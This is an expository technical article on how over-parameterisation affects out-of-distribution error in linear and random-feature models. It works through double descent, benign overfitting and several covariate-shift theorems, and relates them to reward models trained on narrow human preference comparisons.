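# Over-parameterised models and out-of-distribution generalisation, with the consequences for reward models trained on narrow preference data

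## Background: over-parameterised models, distribution shift and reward models

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. An over-parameterised model has more parameters than it needs to match those examples exactly. Most theory about such models concerns in-distribution (ID) inputs, which are new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution. AI developers train reward models on human comparisons to score a language model's responses. They usually gather the comparisons on a narrow range of material and then rely on the scores over a much wider range, so a reward model's inputs are normally OOD. Researchers have variously reported that extra parameters improve performance on OOD inputs, worsen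 it, or make no difference.

### Fitting the data exactly

Let p be the number of parameters and n the number of training examples. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, call p/n the over-parameterisation ratio. A linear model with a ratio above 1 can generally interpolate, meaning it fits every training example exactly, including noise in the labels. Classifiers with many classes need more parameters. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, put the threshold near n times the number of classes, so interpolating the image collection ImageNet, with about a million examples and a thousand classes, may take a billion parameters. A large model is therefore not always over-parameterised. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or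 Different*, points out that large language models are in many cases not over-parameterised, because they train on so much text. Fine-tuning the same model on a few tens of thousands of comparisons makes it heavily over-parameterised.

More than one solution can interpolate the same training data. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with label 5. Infinitely many weight pairs (w₁, w₂) fit this example perfectly, because any pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 does. Three of them are (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2), whose sums of squares are 25, 6.25 and 5. No solution has a sum of squares below 5, so (1, 2) is the minimum-norm interpolator. On a new input (2, 1), the three solutions predict 10, 2.5 and 4. They all fit the training data equally well, so the prediction depends on how the solution is chosen.

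In practice, the training algorithm determines which solution the model reaches. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. If it starts from (0, 0), each step adds some multiple of the training input (1, 2), so the parameters stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2) and stop at the solution on that line. More generally, gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm interpolator in over-parameterised linear regression, a result that *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) treats as well known.

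The example also shows how the model can fail away from the training data. For the input (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2), the fitted model predicts exactly 0 whatever the training label was, because gradient descent never moved the parameters in that direction. If the true answer for this input is far from 0, the model is wrong, and we could not have detected the error from the training data.

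### How extra parameters can lower the error

Excess risk is a model's expected error minus that of the best model in its class. Theorists usually analyse error in two parts, bias and variance, which are defined by retraining the model many times, each time on a fresh training set. Bias measures how far the average of the resulting predictions lies from the truth, and variance measures how widely the individual predictions scatter around that average. Expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, plus any noise in the test label.

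In the textbook account, adding parameters lowers bias and raises variance, so some intermediate size is best. Past the point of interpolation, adding parameters can lower variance instead. For example, if a linear model has p features that all equal 1 and is trained on one example with label y, the minimum-norm solution sets each coefficient to y/p. The sum of the squared coefficients is y²/p, which shrinks as p grows. An error in the label is spread across the coefficients and shrinks in the same way. Hastie and colleagues attribute the fall in variance to this effect of fitting the same labels with more features. Bias can rise as p grows, because n examples determine the coefficients along only n directions of a p-dimensional space, but it can also fall if the added features carry information that the smaller model lacked.

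Belkin and colleagues named the resulting curve double descent. They used a random feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training sets only the output weights. With 10,000 handwritten digits as training data, test error fell and then rose as they added features, peaking at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit the data and had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum. The norm of the coefficients followed the same course. In a one-dimensional illustration with ten data points, going from 40 random features to 4,000 cut the rescaled norm from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

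Larger models are not always better, even in distribution. Hastie and colleagues find the lowest error on the under-parameterised side when the inputs vary equally in all directions and the model has every relevant feature. In the same setting, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) beats the minimum-norm interpolator at every ratio of parameters to training examples if the penalty is well tuned. They also construct a case where each feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables. Every new feature adds information about those variables, so the error keeps falling as p grows without limit.

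Benign overfitting is a stronger property than double descent: the model fits noisy labels exactly, yet its excess risk on new data from the same distribution still goes to zero as the training set grows. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm interpolator has it. Rank the directions of input space by how much the data vary along them, and split off the first k as the important ones. (The theorem fixes k: it is the smallest number for which the total variance left over is at least a constant times n times the largest single variance left over.) Up to constant factors, label noise then contributes to the excess risk in proportion to

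k/n + n/R

where R is the effective number of leftover directions, equal to their plain count when they all have the same variance. The first term is the cost of estimating k important directions from n examples. The second is small only if the leftover directions greatly outnumber the examples, so that the noise can hide in them. But these directions are unimportant only by the standard of the training distribution. If later inputs vary more along them, the hidden noise comes back into the predictions, which is the starting point for a theorem by Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

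### Reward models and their data

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the procedure in detail. They showed hired labelers a Reddit post with two candidate summaries and recorded which one each labeler preferred. They then took a language model that they had already fine-tuned to write summaries, added an output layer that produces a single score r, and trained it to predict the choices. The link from scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

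P(the preferred response wins) = sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are tied, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The loss never reaches zero, so a model that already ranks every training pair correctly can keep lowering it by increasing the score differences.

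Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons and used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, or roughly 20,000 and 100,000 parameters per comparison. The labels are also noisy. On a subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model that reproduces every recorded choice therefore reproduces many that a second careful person would have reversed.

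Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward for further training of the language model, now called the policy. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward, β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained policy and the original model assign to response y on prompt x. They did this partly to keep the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model had seen in training.

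The comparisons are narrow because human judgement is expensive and is more consistent when researchers control the material. Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169, all from an approved list of forums and all with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They recruited labelers through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies, and trained them to agree with the researchers' idea of a good summary. These steps reduce noise but also narrow the data that the reward model learns from.

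Even with broad prompts, the reward model's inputs would shift during reinforcement learning. Each input contains a prompt and a response, and as training improves the policy's score, its responses become less like the ones that people compared. Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly collecting a large batch of comparisons, retraining the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far, and using samples from newer policies for the next batch. Between batches the reward model has to extrapolate, and if the policy is optimised strongly enough against it, true quality can fall while the score still rises, which is called over-optimisation.

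### Four ways for use to differ from training

A theorem about one kind of distribution shift may not apply to another. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the rule linking input to label stays the same. Hao and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts men's weight from their height, built with data from one country and used in another where men are taller but the relation between height and weight is the same. A reward model faces covariate shift when it is trained on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and then has to score summaries of news articles for readers who judge by the same standards.

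The labelling rule itself may change. A spam filter trained on other people's mail works for a new user if everyone roughly agrees on what spam is, but it fails for a user who wants the shop newsletters that the others report. In reward modelling, the raters may have liked brief answers while the eventual users want every step written out, so the same response to the same prompt should get a different score. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) includes a separate term for this disagreement in one of its error bounds. Extra parameters cannot remove the disagreement, because the training data are labelled according to the wrong rule.

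A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in general. For example, if nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. For reward models, the usual worry is length. If the careful answers in the training comparisons were also the long ones, a model that scores length will rank most training pairs correctly but later reward padding. Formally, this can be a case of covariate shift, because the mix of inputs has changed but people's judgement has not. The added difficulty is that the training data support two rules almost equally well. Some theorists expect larger models to rely on the wrong rule more readily.

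Finally, someone may change the inputs deliberately to defeat the model. A spammer respells words until the message gets past the filter. Similarly, someone with access to a reward model can search for a string of characters that raises the score of any bad answer it is appended to. Hao and colleagues distinguish this mathematically from natural shift, which they define as a change to an input that is statistically independent of that input. An adversary instead uses knowledge of the model to choose the worst change for each input.

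Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning cause a shift between natural and adversarial. Nobody intends an attack, but a procedure that selects responses for high scores also selects those the reward model overrates. The shift therefore depends on the model's mistakes, and a theorem that assumes the two are independent does not cover it.

### The puzzle

The classical guarantee for a classifier that trains on one distribution (the source) and works on another (the target) comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. With probability at least 1 − δ over m labelled source examples, every classifier in a given class satisfies

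target error ≤ training error + √[(4/m)(d·ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ))] + distance + λ

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. The distance runs from 0 to 2 and measures how well the best classifier in the class can tell source inputs from target inputs. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error on the two distributions that any single member of the class achieves. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both distributions, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce one that does well on the target.

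An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 carries no information. Ignoring δ, the square-root term passes 1 once d reaches about an eighteenth of m, and it is 2.6 at d = m. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that, for networks of the common ReLU unit (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), d is at least a constant times W·L·log(W/L), with W parameters in L layers. With 20,000 parameters per example, d is so far above m that the bound gives no guarantee.

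The distance term also grows with capacity, because a richer class is better at distinguishing the two distributions. Ben-David and colleagues saw this when they trained a part-of-speech tagger on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With all 3 million raw features, the estimated distance was 1.796 and the tagger's error was 25.3%, though the bound allowed any error rate. A 200-dimensional representation learned from unlabelled text of both kinds reduced the distance to 0.211 and the error to 21.6%. A random 200-dimensional projection had nearly as small a distance, 0.223, but an error of 56.1%, so reducing the number of features was not enough to lower the error.

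A vacuous bound does not predict failure, and in practice large networks do not generally fail. Hao and colleagues note that practitioners repeatedly report better performance from larger networks under substantial distribution shift, even though the classical bound gets looser as networks grow. Larger networks are often more accurate in distribution too, which alone could account for part of the reported gain. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested the theory directly in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, training about 12,000 image classifiers on three collections of shifted data. The theory's assumptions mostly held, but its terms had limited power to predict which networks would do well on a new domain. Some did well even though their internal features made the source and target domains easy to tell apart.

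Wilson attributes the problem to what the older theory measures. VC dimension and the related Rademacher complexity (how well a class of functions can fit random labels) penalise a model for every function it could have represented, including bad ones that training never selects. Some newer bounds depend instead on how far one can compress the trained network. One of them guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters, and recent bounds of this kind tighten as networks grow. However, these bounds apply only to data from the training distribution. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses unseen distributions, but it still uses Rademacher complexity and associates a more complex model with a larger bound.

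Better bounds of the same type may not be enough. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) proves that, for the minimum-norm interpolator, any bound from a broad family that depends on the fitted model must be too large by a constant on some ordinary distribution if it is valid for enough distributions. This holds even without distribution shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore gave up on guarantees that hold for every distribution. They assumed Gaussian inputs, a linear rule with added noise and a random feature model, and calculated the exact error under covariate shift in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and random features grow in proportion.

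## Predicting the effect of extra parameters under covariate shift

### Starting from linear regression

The exact calculation by Tripuraneni and colleagues is easiest to follow from a case with no over-parameterisation: ordinary least squares with m training examples and n₀ input dimensions, where m exceeds n₀ + 1. Take the principal directions of the training inputs, which are perpendicular axes along which the inputs are uncorrelated. Let λ be the variance of the training inputs along one of these directions, and r the variance of the test inputs along the same direction. If the training labels contain noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on new inputs, leaving out any noise in the test labels, is

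σ² · n₀/(m − n₀ − 1) · (average of r/λ over all directions)

Least squares estimates the coefficient for a direction from how the labels change along it. If the training inputs barely vary in that direction, the change in the labels is small relative to the noise and the estimate is poor, which is why λ is in the denominator. A poor estimate affects predictions only to the extent that the test inputs vary along the same direction, which is why r is in the numerator.

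Suppose the training inputs have variance 2 in one third of the directions and 1/2 in the rest. Without a shift, every ratio r/λ is 1. If the test inputs instead have variance 1 in every direction, the ratios become 1/2 and 2. Their average rises to (1/3)(1/2) + (2/3)(2) = 1.5, and the error rises by half. The total variance is unchanged, but more of it lies in directions where the training inputs varied little. A shift can also reduce the error. If the test variances are 8/3 in the first third of the directions and 1/6 in the rest, the total variance is again unchanged, but the average ratio is 2/3 and the error is a third lower than without the shift.

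Below the interpolation threshold, the same shift adds more error to a larger linear model, because it multiplies an error that already grows with model size. With 1,000 examples and 500 dimensions, n₀/(m − n₀ − 1) is about 1, so the harmful shift adds about 0.5σ² to the error. With 900 dimensions, the factor is about 9.1 and the same shift adds about 4.5σ².

### Adding random features

A random feature model can gain parameters while its input dimension stays fixed. Each feature applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, to a random weighted sum of the inputs. Each feature has one trained weight, so the model is over-parameterised when the number of features n₁, also called the width, is larger than the number of training examples m.

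Tripuraneni and colleagues first rank shifts in a way that does not depend on the model. Shift A is easier than shift B if the ratio of A's test variance to B's never falls as we move from the weakest training directions to the strongest, and if A's total test variance is no larger than B's. They call a shift hard if it is harder than no shift. The harmful shift in the example above is hard because its test variance is twice the training variance in the weak directions and half of it in the strong ones.

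When shifts do not change the overall scale of the inputs, a harder shift never lowers the bias. It also never lowers the total error if the noise variance is below a constant that depends on the nonlinearity (about 0.36 for ReLU, with inputs of average variance 1). With noisier labels, a harder shift can lower the total error. Many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked by hardness, because a shift may help in some directions and hurt in others. Tripuraneni and colleagues constructed two such shifts for which the number of features determines which one increases the error more.

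The result about width is simplest without a ridge penalty. Once n₁ exceeds m, their formula for the error on any test distribution reduces to

error = A + B · m/(n₁ − m)

where A and B depend on the data, the shift and the nonlinearity, but not on the number of features. B is never negative, so adding features never raises the error. The bias sits entirely in A and no longer changes with width. Everything that width can still remove is variance.

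The errors below come from solving the formulas for the same hard shift, with ReLU features, half as many input dimensions as examples, and noise of variance 0.1. They are scaled so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

| Number of features | ID error | OOD error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1m | 3.142 | 3.619 | 0.477 |
| 2m | 0.412 | 0.508 | 0.096 |
| 11m | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.058 |
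| no limit | 0.109 | 0.162 | 0.053 |

The difference between OOD and ID error shrinks as the model widens, which Tripuraneni and colleagues prove for hard shifts in general and describe as greater robustness. However, the difference does not shrink to zero, and the ratio of OOD to ID error rises. OOD error is 15% above ID error at 1.1m features and 49% above it in the limit. A wide model is therefore the better choice for reducing absolute error, but not for limiting the proportional increase in error under the shift. Widening from 2m to 11m features removes nine tenths of the error that any widening beyond 2m can remove, and widening further lowers OOD error by at most 0.035.

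The formula also implies that ID and OOD error are linearly related as the width varies, because both are linear in m/(n₁ − m). The slope of OOD error against ID error is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. In the example the slope is 1.14, so each reduction of 0.1 in ID error comes with a reduction of 0.114 in OOD error. Researchers had already observed such linear relations among image classifiers. In the theory, the relation is exactly linear only for over-parameterised models without a ridge penalty. A small penalty curves it slightly, and it curves strongly below the interpolation threshold.

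### Where extra width can hurt

A ridge penalty creates exceptions, for example when the shift changes the overall scale of the inputs. A random feature's response to its input is partly linear, and for some nonlinear functions the strength of this linear part depends on the size of the inputs. If it is stronger on the test inputs than on the training inputs, the model overestimates every coefficient. The ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients and partly offsets this, but adding features weakens the penalty's effect. Tripuraneni and colleagues show this for the function x·exp(−x²), using test inputs with a quarter of the training variance. At a fixed penalty, the error starts to rise again as the over-parameterised model gets wider. Choosing the best penalty for the shifted data at each width removes the rise.

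This exception matters less for common networks. The linear part of ReLU has the same strength at every input scale, so ReLU features do not overshoot in this way. Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which keep the scale of their internal inputs roughly constant.

The choice of penalty causes problems even when the scale does not change. Developers usually tune the penalty on held-out data from the training distribution. Tripuraneni and colleagues find that, for hard shifts, the OOD error can then go up and down as the width grows, whereas it never rises if the penalty is tuned on data from the shifted distribution. In the limit of infinite width, with the scale unchanged, the best penalty is the same for every shift, so the two ways of tuning agree for very wide models. This is a separate reason to use wide models when the only validation data are narrow.

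### Limits of the random feature results

The theory makes strong assumptions: Gaussian inputs, a frozen first layer, and true coefficients with no preferred direction. In its large-size limit, the model can learn only linear functions of the inputs, however many features it has. The theory therefore cannot describe a large model that learns a concept a small one misses, though learning such concepts may be the main reason to want a larger model in practice. It does show that extra parameters can reduce OOD error without any such learning, by reducing variance.

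Later work has relaxed some of the technical conditions but still assumes frozen features. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives exact formulas for random features under covariate shift when training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) calculates corrections for models of finite width. The corrected test error depends on how the random features vary jointly on training and test inputs, so we cannot work it out from the model's behaviour on training inputs alone. The correction can be inaccurate even for wide models, because weak regularisation can amplify the random fluctuations that the approximation leaves out.

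### Strong and weak directions

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, study a simpler model but describe the shift in more detail. They return to linear regression, now with more input dimensions than examples, and analyse the minimum-norm interpolator. Their bounds hold at finite sizes, so the dimension can grow much faster than the amount of data. They assume that the training data meet the conditions for benign overfitting and that the training and test inputs have the same principal directions.

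From here on, n is the number of training examples. Call the k directions with the largest training variance strong and the rest weak. Let the shift multiply the variance of the inputs by α in every strong direction and by β in every weak one. Up to constant factors, and in units of the label-noise variance, the variance part of the OOD error is

α · k/n + β · n/Rₖ

With α = β = 1 this is the in-distribution result of Bartlett and colleagues. Rₖ is the effective rank of the weak directions:

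Rₖ = (sum of their variances)² / (sum of their squared variances)

If one of 10,000 otherwise equal weak directions has 10,000 times the variance of each of the others, the effective rank drops from 10,000 to about 4. The noise can then spread over only a few directions, although the model has as many parameters as before.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 10 strong directions, so that k/n is 0.01. The table gives the formula's value for two effective ranks.

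| Shift | Rₖ = 10⁴ | Rₖ = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 1, β = 1) | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Weak directions vary 5 times as much (α = 1, β = 5) | 0.51 | 0.015 |
| Strong directions vary 5 times as much (α = 5, β = 1) | 0.15 | 0.051 |

Raising the effective rank a hundredfold reduces the error under a shift in the weak directions from 0.51 to 0.015. Under a shift in the strong directions, the error falls only from 0.15 to 0.051. No effective rank can bring it below 0.05, because that part comes from estimating 10 coefficients from 1,000 examples, and only more examples would reduce it. Mallinar and colleagues state that, as the sample grows, the error still goes to zero if β grows more slowly than Rₖ/n and α more slowly than n/k. Over-parameterisation raises the limit on β but does not affect the limit on α.

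The two parts of a shift can also have opposite effects on the error. Suppose the test inputs vary twice as much in the strong directions and a tenth as much in the weak ones (α = 2, β = 0.1). At an effective rank of 10⁴, the error is 0.03, well below the in-distribution value of 0.11. At 10⁶, it is about 0.020, nearly twice the in-distribution value of 0.011. Mallinar and colleagues call a model mildly over-parameterised if the weak directions determine whether such a shift helps or hurts, and severely over-parameterised if the strong ones do. In this example, the boundary is at an effective rank of about 90,000. In simulations with 60 examples and 10 strong directions, they also saw the shift go from helping to hurting as they increased the input dimension.

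The total variance of the test inputs is therefore a poor guide to how much a shift will harm a model. In the mild regime, inputs with more total variance than the training data can be easier for the model if the increase is in the strong directions. A model whose OOD error is lower than its ID error is also not necessarily the better choice. In the last example, the severely over-parameterised model loses accuracy under the shift and the mildly over-parameterised one gains, but the severely over-parameterised model still has the lower OOD error.

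### Blurred and noisy images

Mallinar and colleagues tested the predictions on CIFAR-10C, which adds corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. They trained linear interpolators to tell dogs from trucks using each image's 3,072 raw pixel values. This setup breaks two of their assumptions, because no linear rule generated the labels and the principal directions of the corrupted images differ slightly from those of the clean ones.

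Blurring an image removes fine detail, which reduces the variance in the weak directions. As the theory predicts, the interpolators did better on blurred images than on clean ones. Random pixel noise adds variance in the weak directions, and the interpolators did worse on noisy images. When Mallinar and colleagues applied both blur and noise to the same images, the images varied less than the training data in the strong directions and more in the weak ones. This combination helped the severely over-parameterised models and hurt the mildly over-parameterised ones, as the theory also predicts.

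Mallinar and colleagues also varied the degree of over-parameterisation by cutting the training set from 2,000 images to 500 while keeping the number of parameters at 3,072. With no added label noise, the interpolator's excess error fell from 0.303 to 0.252 on blurred images and from 0.467 to 0.313 on noisy ones, so the difference between the two errors shrank from 0.164 to 0.061. A linear model with 3,072 inputs has its error peak near 3,072 examples, and the smaller training set moved the model away from that peak. The experiment supports the theory of the peak, but it does not measure the effect of adding parameters while keeping the data the same.

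### Input dimension is not parameter count

In linear regression the input dimension p is also the number of parameters, so the theory cannot separate their effects. In a neural network we can change one without the other. Mallinar and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 200 synthetic examples, with either 20 or 2,000 input dimensions, until the networks fitted the noisy labels almost exactly. Each hidden layer had either 512 or 2,048 units.

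With 2,000 input dimensions, the networks responded to the shifts as the linear theory predicts, and the shifts predicted to help reduced the error. With 20 input dimensions, the error was lowest in distribution, and even the shift predicted to help increased it, though by less than the harmful one. The width of the hidden layers made no difference to either pattern. Even the narrower network with 20 inputs had over half a million parameters for 200 examples, so extreme over-parameterisation was not enough to make it behave like the linear interpolator.

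A larger experiment used ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11.7 million parameters. That is far more than the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, but each image has only 3,072 dimensions. When trained until it fitted the labels, ResNet-18 behaved like the networks with 20 inputs, in that both blur and noise raised its error above its error on clean images.

These results do not refute the width result of Tripuraneni and colleagues. The experiments compared only two widths, and both networks were already far beyond the point where they could fit 200 examples. In the random feature formula, most of the benefit of width comes just past that point. The experiments do rule out the common shortcut of reading "dimension" as "parameters" in a theorem about linear models and concluding that a wider network will be robust to shifts in weak directions. In the linear theory, the protection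 comes from the effective rank of the data. Adding hidden units does not change the data, and the linear theory does not cover whether it creates useful weak directions inside the network.

### When the labelling rule changes

Everything so far assumes pure covariate shift. Mallinar and colleagues also cover the case where the labelling rule changes. Their bound on the OOD error then has a third term in addition to the bias and the variance. This term is the average squared difference between the two rules' outputs on the target inputs.

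Suppose the true rule in training scores an answer by its correctness c alone, while the true rule on the new task is c − 0.5·l, where l is the answer's length relative to the average. If l has variance 4 among the target inputs, the mean squared difference between the two rules is 0.5² × 4 = 1. This difference doesn't depend on the sample size, the number of parameters or anything else about the fitted model, so a model that learns the training rule perfectly has an error of 1 on the new task. A worse model might have a lower error if its mistakes happen to bring it closer to the new rule, but improving its fit to the training rule moves its error towards 1, not 0. The difference between the rules also grows if the target inputs vary more in length. With a length variance of 16, it would be 4.

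Even when the true rule stays the same, a similar problem arises if the model class cannot represent it. The best straight line through one part of a curve is not the best line through another part, so the best approximation on the training inputs can differ from the best one on the target inputs. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) reviews results for kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on a very large set of fixed features. If the class contains the true rule, and the ratio of an input's probability in use to its probability in training is bounded, then the standard method is minimax optimal, meaning that no other method has a better worst-case rate of learning. If the class does not contain the true rule, the standard method can fail to converge to the best approximation for the target inputs, even with unlimited data. Extra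 capacity can help here in a way it cannot when the rule itself changes, because a larger class may contain the true rule when a smaller one does not.

The form of the labels can also change between training and use. In *Task Shift*, LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar (2025) trained minimum-norm interpolators on only the sign of a linear rule's output, then tested them on predicting the output itself. For rules with few nonzero coefficients, they prove that this fails even with the most favourable input distribution, unless the rule has one particular overall size. The interpolator shrinks the true coefficients, and the binary labels give no information about their original size. But it shrinks them in an orderly way, so the largest fitted coefficients still identify the inputs that matter. If the rule uses t inputs, keeping the t largest coefficients and refitting them on a few real-valued examples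 leaves an error proportional to t divided by the number of new examples. Reward models also learn from binary choices and then supply real-valued scores. The parallel is inexact because how often people disagree about a pair gives some information about the size of the difference, while the noiseless signs in *Task Shift* give none.

### Removing weak directions instead of adding them

The formula with α and β requires the training and test inputs to have the same principal directions. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, drop this requirement. Their bounds cover ridge regression, with the minimum-norm interpolator as a special case, and apply to test inputs with any covariance. The variance still has two parts, but more general measures of the shift in the strong and weak directions replace α and β. The training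 data still need many weak directions of similar size. For the test data, essentially only the overall size of the variation in the weak directions matters, not whether it is spread over thousands of directions or concentrated in a few. This is because having many weak training directions spreads the noise so widely that almost any test input picks up very little of it.

This protection fails if the test inputs vary too much in the weak directions. Tang and colleagues give an example with a few strong training directions of variance 1 and about √n weak ones with variance of order 1/√n. Ridge regression with a suitable penalty has an excess risk of order 1/n when the test inputs do not vary in the weak directions. If they instead have variance 1 in every direction, the excess risk under the same penalty does not fall as n grows, and no other penalty brings it below order 1/√n. With n = 10,000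 training examples, and ignoring constants, 1/n is 0.0001 and 1/√n is 0.01.

Principal component regression achieves the faster rate in the same example. It uses the training inputs to estimate the k strongest directions, then runs ordinary least squares on only those. Every other direction gets a coefficient of zero, so there is no fitted noise in those directions for the test inputs to amplify. The method relies on a clear gap in variance between strong and weak directions, and on the true rule depending only on the strong ones. If part of the rule lies in the weak directions, principal component regression misses that part, though ridge regression recovers little of it either.

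The example has fewer weak directions than training examples, so it needs the ridge penalty to limit the effect of noise, which a larger number of weak directions could otherwise do. It shows that adding parameters is not the only remedy for a shift in weak directions, and may not be the best one, but it does not show that over-parameterised models fail under every large shift. When the useful signal lies in a few known directions, discarding the rest can work better.

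### Adding a few examples from the target

The results above assume that the model never trains on data from the target distribution. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analyse a method that trains on both source and target data. It first fits the minimum-norm interpolator to the source data, then finds the nearest solution to that interpolator that fits every target example exactly. The target data determine the coefficients in the directions they cover, and the source data determine the rest.

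Source data reduce the bias but add variance, since their labels are noisy too. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, Kim and colleagues work out exactly when the exchange is worthwhile. Let D be the squared size of the difference between the two labelling rules, divided by the squared size of the target rule. Let Q be the squared size of the target rule divided by the noise variance of the source labels. With s source examples and p dimensions, using the source data lowers the expected error if and only if D is below 1 and

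Q · (1 − D) > p/(p − s − 1)

With 500 source examples, D = 0.5 and Q = 3, the left side is 1.5. At 1,000 dimensions, the right side is 2.0 and the source data do harm. At 10,000 dimensions, the right side is 1.05 and the source data help, but the 500 examples cover only a twentieth of the space instead of half, and they reduce the error by less than 1% of the squared size of the target rule. Extra dimensions therefore make data labelled under a different rule safer to reuse but less useful. At 10,000 dimensions, the gain is largest at about 1,830 source examples and declines beyond that because the source model approaches its interpolation threshold.

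Kim and colleagues also identify a kind of covariate shift that need not increase error. If the source inputs have α times the variance of the target inputs in every direction, the bias stays the same and the variance added by the source labels is divided by α. Each source example is therefore more useful when the source inputs range more widely than the target inputs (α above 1). When they range more narrowly (α below 1), the source labels add more variance.

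## Widening or ensembling a model that already does well in distribution

A model can come close to the lowest achievable error on its training distribution and still make large errors after a distribution shift. Hao and colleagues analyse this in a random feature model with ReLU units. As the training set grows, the model's in-distribution excess risk goes to zero, but its out-of-distribution excess risk does not. Adding features or averaging several such models removes only part of the remaining out-of-distribution error.

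### The model and the shift

Let n be the number of training examples and p the input dimension. From here on, m is the width (the number of random features), not the number of examples. Each label is g(x) plus noise of variance σ², where g may be nonlinear. The random weights in the first layer have variance 1/p, and training finds the minimum-norm interpolator of the n noisy labels. Hao and colleagues assume that the model class can represent g almost perfectly, so the excess error comes from learning on a finite, noisy sample.

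The shift adds a random vector δ to x, independent of both x and the label noise. The correct output for the shifted input is g(x + δ), so this is a covariate shift. A constant τ sets how strong the shift may be, and the OOD excess risk is the value under the worst shift allowed. Let V be the total variance of the training inputs over all directions. A direction is weak if its training variance is at most V/(bn), where b is a constant, and strong otherwise. The shift has to respect three limits:

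- In every direction, the variance of δ is at most τ.
- In the weak directions, the variance of δ is at most τ times the largest training variance found in any weak direction.
- In the strong directions, the ratios of δ's variance to the training variance add up to at most τ, or possibly τn.

The formal assumption gives the last limit as τ, but the discussion after it gives τn. Hao and colleagues have posted only one version, in March 2024, so there is no revision to check. The proof suggests that τn is correct. One term in the upper bound on the OOD error is the sum of these ratios divided by n, and the theorem gives this term as σ²τ. If the sum were at most τ, the term would instead shrink to zero as n grew. The lower bound on the OOD error is the same either way, because its proof uses only shifts in the weak directions.

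The theorems also assume benign overfitting conditions like those of Bartlett and colleagues. They require at least n⁴ input dimensions for n training examples, and at least as many features as input dimensions. With 1,000 examples, that means at least a trillion of each. The "narrow" model in these results is therefore already extremely over-parameterised, and the theorems concern the effect of widening it further.

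### A bounded improvement

In distribution, the part of the excess risk due to label noise is at most a constant times

σ² · (n^(−1/8) + k/n + n/R)

where k is the number of strong directions and R the effective number of weak ones. All three terms go to zero under the assumptions, and so does a separate bias term. The first falls very slowly. It is 0.32 at 10,000 examples and 0.18 at a million, although this is an upper bound and the true error may fall faster.

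For the OOD excess risk, Hao and colleagues prove a lower bound, a constant times

σ²τ · (p/m + w)

where w is the share of the training inputs' total variance that lies in the weak directions. The number of examples does not appear, so the bound stays put as the training set grows, provided that p/m and w do.

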